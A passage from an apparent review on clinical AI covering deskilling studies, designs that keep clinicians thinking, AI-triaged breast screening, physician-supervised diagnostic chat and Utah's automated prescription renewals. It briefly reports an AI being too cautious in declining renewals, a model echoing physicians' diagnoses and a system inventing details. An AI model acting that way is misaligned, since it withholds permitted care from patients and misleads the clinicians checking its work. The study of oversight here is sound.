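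The change in patients is the more serious problem. The later patients were younger (a median of 59, compared with 62), and adenomas are much less common in younger people. Budzyń and colleagues respond that the later group also included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection, and that the fall remained after adjustment. But the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and for more than a third of patients, the researchers didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy.

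The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's fall could be due to chance. If the women's rate had held steady, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. Groups with unusually high figures tend to fall back towards the average, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

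*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises the common but less convincing objection that adenomas per colonoscopy and detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. Adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the main result, and advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a large fall.

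Even if the software caused the decline, three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose their skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain the result because such experienced doctors' skills would not change much in so short a period, but that argument also counts against deskilling. Their own explanation is mostly about effort. They suggest that reliance on AI leaves clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it.

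In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may focus more on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

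### Later studies

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

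| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish one, where the ratio was 0.69, is therefore unlikely in this group.

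The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after doctors stop using the software, which would point to reduced effort more than lost skill. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

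The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost entirely because the doctors with high rates did more of the later colonoscopies. If each doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. So these doctors barely improved over about 17 months, a period in which trainees might be expected to get better. The software could have slowed their learning without lowering their rates, and the trial couldn't rule this out because it had no group trained without AI.

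*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) is a three-year study of a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Across 4,712 colonoscopies, doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the software. The doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, so this study also can't show how they would have progressed without it.

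Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data, suggesting that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, among equal numbers of patients. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed. Their explanation seems more likely, but the study can't rule out distraction.

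The largest recent study could have tested for deskilling but didn't. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares US veterans' hospitals that were randomly selected to receive the software with others that were not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. In their Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because doctors in the control groups also used AI on other days. The veterans' control hospitals had no such exposure, and the software still helped. If the researchers switched it off for a few weeks and compared the doctors' detection with that of the control hospitals, they would have much better evidence on deskilling than any study so far.

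### When AI helps people learn

Some evidence suggests that trainees can learn from these systems. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI with three who had learned without it. The AI-trained doctors had used the same product as the centres in Budzyń's study. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group had a detection rate of 35.5% and the other group 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent prompts had taught them to look carefully.

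With only three doctors in each group, one or two talented trainees could account for the gap. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a range of 14% to 36% among trainees elsewhere. Randomised trials have so far tested whether the software helps while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five of them and finds that trainees detect more adenomas with the software. It calls their later performance without the software the priority question for research.

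Outside medicine, researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without AI, then measured their skills without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better in practice but worse in a later unaided test than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor, with built-in guidance, largely avoided this harm. In another randomised experiment, by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. But Karny and colleagues found that AI help improved performance at the time and had no detectable effect on skill afterwards.

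In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. They asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was removed. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which would explain part of the difference. These experiments all tested short-term learning, so they are more relevant to trainees than to doctors with decades of practice.

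A likely reason for the mixed results is that the tools differ in how much thinking people do before they see the answer. Colonoscopy software can mark a growth before the doctor has noticed it, and doesn't explain why. AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, responds to what the clinician has already written and explains its concern. Its users gradually triggered fewer red alerts on the first check. The mathematics experiment also suggests that the form of help matters. None of these clinical studies varied the timing of the advice or the reasons given for it and then tested clinicians without the tool, so how much each matters is still a guess.

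Teachers can also mistake assisted performance for skill. A supervisor who saw only the Norwegian results from the period with the software would have concluded that the less experienced doctors were improving quickly. But once the software was gone, their adjusted odds of finding a polyp were almost exactly what they had been at the start.

### Checking a system without the skill to do its job

Clinicians need less skill to catch a system's false alarms than to catch its misses. If the software marks a harmless fold of bowel as a growth, a doctor of modest ability can look at the spot and dismiss it. If the software misses a growth, the doctor has to search the whole bowel as if the software weren't there. A loss of searching skill would therefore do the most harm when the system misses something.

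Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why an organisation might let this skill decline even when its managers foresee the consequences. The better an automated checker works, the less human skill adds while it is running, so paying for practice seems less worthwhile. In their illustration, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. On these numbers, the best checker still catches more errors overall unless it is out of action at least 19% of the time. But the model assumes that staff know when the checker has failed, and nothing alerts a doctor when the software overlooks a growth.

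Other professions require regular practice. Gan and Gan describe US rules that require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and nuclear reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass a yearly test. The pilots' rule may not protect the skills most relevant to medicine, because research suggests that automation erodes the thinking involved in flying more than the handling of the controls. The EU's AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems but does not specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

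The decline in Poland was noticed only because clinicians worked without the software on some days during the trial. A clinic that used it for every patient would have no unaided detection rate to track, so its managers could easily miss a similar decline.

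## Which designs keep clinicians thinking while the system speaks up?

To keep clinicians thinking, a decision system can ask for their own answer before it shows advice, make them pause, warn them when the advice is doubtful, or explain its reasoning. The first two methods tend to reduce the use of good advice as well as bad. Case-specific warnings could avoid this, but there is little evidence that they do. Explanations can increase trust or take up time without making clinicians more accurate.

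### Answering before or after the advice

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two times for showing AI results to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible abnormalities. An AI model gave a confidence score for each abnormality and flagged those scoring 60% or more. One group saw these results from the start. The other group recorded their own answers first, then saw the results and could revise their answers.

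The flag strongly influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start. They reported 48% of the abnormalities that the model rated just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the model's confidence was almost the same for both. Radiologists who answered before seeing the flag reported 40% and 25%.

But the radiologists who answered first hardly used the advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, even though the model was more accurate than they were. For the abnormalities on which experts were most likely to agree, accuracy was as follows:

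| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

When clinicians saw the advice from the start, they did two points better if the model was right and four points worse if it was wrong than when they answered first. On these figures, seeing the advice from the start is better if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. The model was right about 94% of the time across all abnormalities, so asking for an answer first probably didn't help overall, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

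Radiologists who saw the advice from the start were also more likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. When they found an abnormality that needed urgent care and the model hadn't flagged it, they did so in 22% of cases, compared with 9% in the other group. Asking a colleague is a sensible response to a disagreement, and it suggests that they had thought about the advice.

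Physicians who answer first may revise more readily if the system discusses their answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after they answered questions about written cases. When physicians answered first, the model wrote a comparison of its views with theirs, and they then had to keep or revise their answers. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. Physicians who consulted the model from the start scored 85%. The difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but those who started with the model did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

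One possible reason is that the model copied the physicians who answered first. It received their answers along with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any answers. A model that repeats the physician's diagnoses is a poor check on them, so designers could have it finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

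Other evidence is more favourable to answering first. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with a language model's help and 37.2% without it. They rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the model's suggestions. But the model alone scored 77.1%, so with its help they closed only about half the gap between their unaided score and the model's.

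### Offering a list instead of an answer

A system can also speak up early without giving an answer. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England and nine simulated patients. Each patient's symptoms could suggest a more common illness than the real one, such as irritable bowel syndrome when the patient had ovarian cancer.

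The GPs read some background and the reason for the visit, then asked for any further details they wanted. One group first saw a list of about 17 possible diagnoses, in random order, for at least 20 seconds. Another group gave a diagnosis and then saw which others they had not yet ruled out. A third group got no list.

GPs diagnosed 69% of cases correctly with the early list, 65% with the late one and 63% without a list. Only the early list was clearly better than none, and it produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The gap between the early and late lists is small, so the trial is weaker evidence about timing than it first appears.

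Still, the advantage of an early list makes sense. A GP who sees ovarian cancer on the list before asking any questions may ask about symptoms they would otherwise have skipped. The list doesn't show which diagnosis is right, so the GP has to work that out.

For treatment decisions, a direct recommendation may prompt more thought than a list. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult written cases and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each physician saw AI advice in one of three forms and also decided one case without it. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

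| Form of advice | Decisions with a top-rated treatment | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid, although no form of advice differed significantly from having none. The researchers had expected lists to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar but better plan, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressors.

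Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder, five of whom had been given a single recommendation. One said it "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Some of those given several options found the conflicting suggestions confusing. So firm advice doesn't necessarily stop people thinking, at least when they are specialists with time to consider it. These physicians typically spent almost two minutes on each case.

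### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to reason about it. Medicine used versions of this, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 members of the public looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

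Some participants saw the system's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. These three forcing designs produced similar results, so the table combines them. It shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The first column is calculated from the other two.

| | Meals the AI got right | Meals the AI got wrong | All meals |
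|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate advice and explanation | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but it also reduced the benefit of right advice. On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The AI's actual error rate was close to that, so the overall results were almost the same with and without forcing. With a more accurate AI, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy.

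Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the forcing designs. Clinicians may therefore dislike the designs that help them most, and those who don't enjoy effortful thinking may benefit less.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinical experiment with more discouraging results. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that an AI system had been 96% accurate in testing, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half had to answer before they saw the system's advice.

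Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the last set, participants who answered before seeing the advice got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that answering first helped. That group's initial answers were about as accurate as before, so they must have abandoned many correct ones.

Their confidence in those first answers had also fallen, which suggests they doubted themselves more than the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said without being asked that the system had become less reliable. The veterinary radiologists rarely changed an answer. They were specialists doing familiar work, while almost half of the people judging heart sounds had no professional experience. Answering first probably protects clinicians only if they have good reason to trust their own answer.

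The wider evidence is mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods that help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing may work only in some tasks, so a hospital can't assume that an extra step will make its clinicians more careful.

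### Warning about the advice itself

Unlike a compulsory pause, a warning can treat good and bad advice differently. The simplest kind indicates when the system is unsure. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with some of the participants who got meal advice immediately, by also showing them the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. This made no significant difference to their performance.

A system could also have other models check its recommendations. With three other language models, for example, the physician would see a green light if all three approved a recommendation and a red light otherwise.

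Such a light would be useful only if the checking models made different mistakes from the first model and from each other. Suppose each of the three checking models wrongly approves 20 out of 100 bad recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve fewer than 1 in 100. If they all make the same mistakes, the physician will see a green light on 20 of the 100.

Language models may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. They may all repeat an outdated guideline, for example, or miss a fact the clinician never recorded. A false green light could then be worse than none, because the physician would think the advice had been checked.

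Physicians might also learn to ignore red lights. If bad recommendations are rare, most red lights may be false alarms, as with drug alerts.

Telling clinicians how accurate a system was in testing is simpler, but it doesn't help them find the bad recommendations and may mislead them. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led their participants to trust the failing AI and question their own judgement. A hospital that displays such a figure needs to keep checking that it is still true.

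Another approach is to show advice only when it is likely to help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On average, AI advice did not improve their accuracy. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice made radiologists less accurate. Rajpurkar proposed showing advice only to clinicians who are unsure.

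Hiding advice from confident clinicians would spare them some interruptions, but it would fail to warn those who are wrong. The button version of AI Consult in Kenya had this weakness, because clinicians tended not to press the button when a case looked familiar. It seems safer to hide advice when the AI's confidence is low than when the clinician's is high, provided the AI's confidence is estimated accurately.

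### Explaining the advice

Explanations should help clinicians spot bad advice, but only if clinicians check the explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Who Does What?* cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are.

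The breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, described in the section on tone, tested four levels of explanation. The 28 clinicians first judged ten images without help, then ten with each version of the AI's advice:

| What the AI showed | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% |
| Diagnosis, probabilities and tumour location | 66.3% |
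| All of these, with high- and low-confidence areas of the tumour | 66.8% |

Clinicians did better with any of these versions than without AI, but showing the tumour's location made them about seven points less accurate than showing the diagnosis alone. Their trust did not change significantly. They found the fullest version harder to understand than the simplest and took about 55% longer to decide with it. But everyone saw the versions in the same order, so fatigue or harder images near the end may explain part of the decline.

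Language models can now show much more of their work. An agentic model can use tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it reasons. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 model with these tools switched on and off. Three physicians reviewed the model's work on 315 cases from sources such as exams and textbooks.

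In one case, a young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it checked whether adenosine was safe in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. The physician could see each step and the guideline.

Physicians preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases. Its final answer was correct in about 110, so in at least about 155 cases they preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The tool-using model was still right more often than the version without tools, so some of the extra trust was deserved.

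The physicians also ranked three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They put the tool-using model first in 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong (24%), which Yan and colleagues call over-reliance. That term may be too harsh, because the physicians had to put one answer first even if all three were wrong, and ranking at random would have put this model first a third of the time. When its answer was correct, they put it first in all but five cases. They therefore seem to have been better at recognising a good answer than at judging the reasoning behind it. None of them had to make a treatment decision, so the study can't show how often they would have acted on a wrong answer.

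### Time and real patients

| Design | Extra time | Most realistic test described here |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer before advice | None detected with dog X-rays; about a minute per case with GPT-4, possibly due to chance | Archived images and recordings, written cases |
| Compulsory wait | 30 seconds each time | Photographs of meals |
| Early list of diagnoses | At least 20 seconds to read, but no detectable increase overall | Actors playing patients |
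| Detailed explanation | Decisions took about 55% longer | Archived breast images |
| Visible reasoning | Not measured, though physicians found some of it long and repetitive | Exam and textbook cases |

The one-minute figure in the first row may be an underestimate. Six physicians in the answer-first group of Everett and colleagues' trial didn't follow the procedure in every case. With those six excluded, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case, a statistically significant difference.

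None of these experiments involved patients receiving care. The closest was Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, in which 34 GPs saw actors in simulated consultations, with and without early suggestions in their usual record system.

Researchers can't ethically plant wrong advice in real care, but they could randomly assign clinicians to different versions of a working tool. AI Consult would be a good candidate because its automatic version comments only after the clinician has written something, and nobody has compared this with giving advice earlier.

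Such a trial would also show whether clinicians have the extra time. AI Consult checks the notes seven or eight times per visit, so a 30-second wait at each check would add nearly four minutes to a visit that took 13 minutes without the tool. A clinic would probably have to reserve the wait for red alerts.

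## How much can be automated, and who answers for the decision?

Most of the systems described so far advise a clinician, who then decides, but some newer ones take over part of the work. In Swedish breast screening, software has chosen whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram. In a Google experiment, an AI system interviewed patients and drafted plans for a physician to approve. In Utah, a company hopes to have AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A large randomised trial supports the Swedish approach, while the evidence for the other two is much weaker. The law is unsettled, especially on who is to blame when a patient comes to harm.

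### One reader or two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. The MASAI trial compared this with a method in which AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and used the score to assign one radiologist or two. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one method or the other.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. Having one radiologist instead of two read every mammogram would have cut the reading by 50%, so most mammograms must have had only one reader.

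Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some are cancers the radiologists missed, and others are fast-growing ones that appeared later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The first row of the table is calculated from the sensitivity and the number of interval cancers.

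| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the AI method was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University promises "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38, compared with 48 without it) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43, compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

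Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, and only about 33 fewer even at the favourable end of the confidence interval. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment later, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Both count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Comparing how many cancers are found in each group at the next screening would help to separate them, because cancers found early should be missing from that round.

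The obvious danger of this method is that the software may score a cancer as low-risk. Only one reader would then check the case, probably without a mark from the software, and readers who expect marks may search less carefully. The trial's results already include any such cases, because the researchers compared the two methods as a whole. The results are reassuring about this software when used by these radiologists, but a screening programme with a different product or less experienced readers would need its own evidence.

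MASAI is still the best evidence in this area that AI can safely take over some of the work. The trial measured a patient outcome and limited the software to marking suspicious spots and determining whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram. At least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### A draft for a physician to approve

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a system built on a Google language model. It interviews the patient by text chat but must not offer a diagnosis or any advice specific to that patient. A second program checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note and draft message alongside the transcript, edits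 them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians did not know who had written each draft.

| | Drafts by AI | Drafts by physicians | Drafts by nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
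|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Supervisor sent the message | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 4 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Another Google model scored the first row, and independent physicians judged the last two. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the human interviewers. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they talk to the patient, but here they had to keep it to themselves and interview by text chat, without training for the task. All the authors worked for Google's parent company, which paid for the study.

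The supervisors' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in four cases and made it worse in 13. The supervisors weren't necessarily careless, since a good draft has more room to get worse than a poor one, and the independent physicians may simply have disagreed with them. But those physicians also thought that the supervisors had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of cases. The 93% approval rate is therefore poor evidence that the plans were good.

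Supervisors did better with facts they could check. g-AMIE sometimes invented or left out details, about as often as the human interviewers did. In one case it overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that supervisors consistently corrected such errors, probably because the transcript was on the same screen. But supervisors couldn't use the transcript to find information nobody had asked about, and g-AMIE covered only 64% of the warning signs the scenario writers had listed. That was still more than either human group covered, and a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them.

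Supervising the AI took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. The two studies differed in other ways, so the true saving is uncertain. The AI's notes were long, and supervisors found the work demanding. In a busy clinic, the easiest way to save more time would be to read less of the notes. Physicians who mostly review drafts might also lose practice at interviewing patients.

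The original version of the system, AMIE, has since interviewed real patients with urgent complaints at an academic primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the human supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, although it couldn't see the patients' records. But the supervisors watched in real time, which takes more staff time than reviewing a draft later. The study shows that such interviews can go well under close supervision, but it doesn't show whether a later review would catch dangerous interviews.

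Approval may be worth having even if it rarely improves a plan, because it might prevent a disaster once in a thousand cases. Sixty scenarios are too few to show whether it does.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting the company Doctronic use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions. State law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive such rules for companies testing AI. Utah and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

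A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database and asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI, and they or the patient can request a physician's review.

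Physician review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The agreement originally covered 192 drugs. It excluded warfarin but included the newer blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also included ibuprofen, which increases the risk of bleeding when combined with either. Safety therefore depends heavily on the check for interactions and on patients remembering what else they take. The state has since removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, from the list because of safety concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

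Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

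These figures come from a small sample, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The 97% figure is also generous, since it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. More importantly, the physicians judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If that information left out a sign of bleeding, both would approve the blood thinner and the case would count as agreement. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internists, argued in a letter about the pilot that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

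The first two phases are also too small to reveal rare dangers. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, and each patient had one renewal, there would be a 78% chance of no such mistake among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance of none among the first 1,250. In the third phase, physicians would never see at least nine in ten of these mistakes, and they would find the rest only after the prescription had gone out. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians check only 10% of cases in the second phase. If that is now the plan, they will have reviewed far fewer decisions before the third phase than the agreement promised.

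Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. In April 2026 it recommended suspending the programme immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable drugs for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Inquirer that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

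The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This answers the worry about present safety well enough, but not the board's main objection, which was about what happens once physicians stop approving each renewal.

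About three months after the launch, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but that it had no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately trying to fool the system, though the state judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician had to approve every renewal, so these results provide little evidence of how safe the system would be without that approval.

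There is a reasonable case for trying automated prescription renewals. Most of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, and a patient who can't get a renewal may go without a drug they need. Doctors also often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so automated renewal should be compared with a quick sign-off rather than a full consultation. A randomised trial could make that comparison by tracking patients' missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions. Utah plans to collect data on benefits later, but the main measure so far has been agreement between the AI and physicians.

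The range of tasks is growing. In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover first-time acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). Nolla Health's acne system also has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Acne is rarely dangerous, but a first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has yet decided that the patient should have the drug.

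### What European law asks of oversight

The EU's AI Act sets rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, a group that covers most software for diagnosis or treatment. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
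- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Another article requires the hospital or clinic to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The wording on automation bias calls only for the maker to help people stay aware of the tendency, and sets no standard for how often they must catch a mistake. A maker might try to comply by providing a training module and a line of warning text, but the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did much worse when the advice contained errors. Regulators could ask for better evidence, such as an experiment that gives clinicians deliberately wrong advice and measures how much of it they reject.

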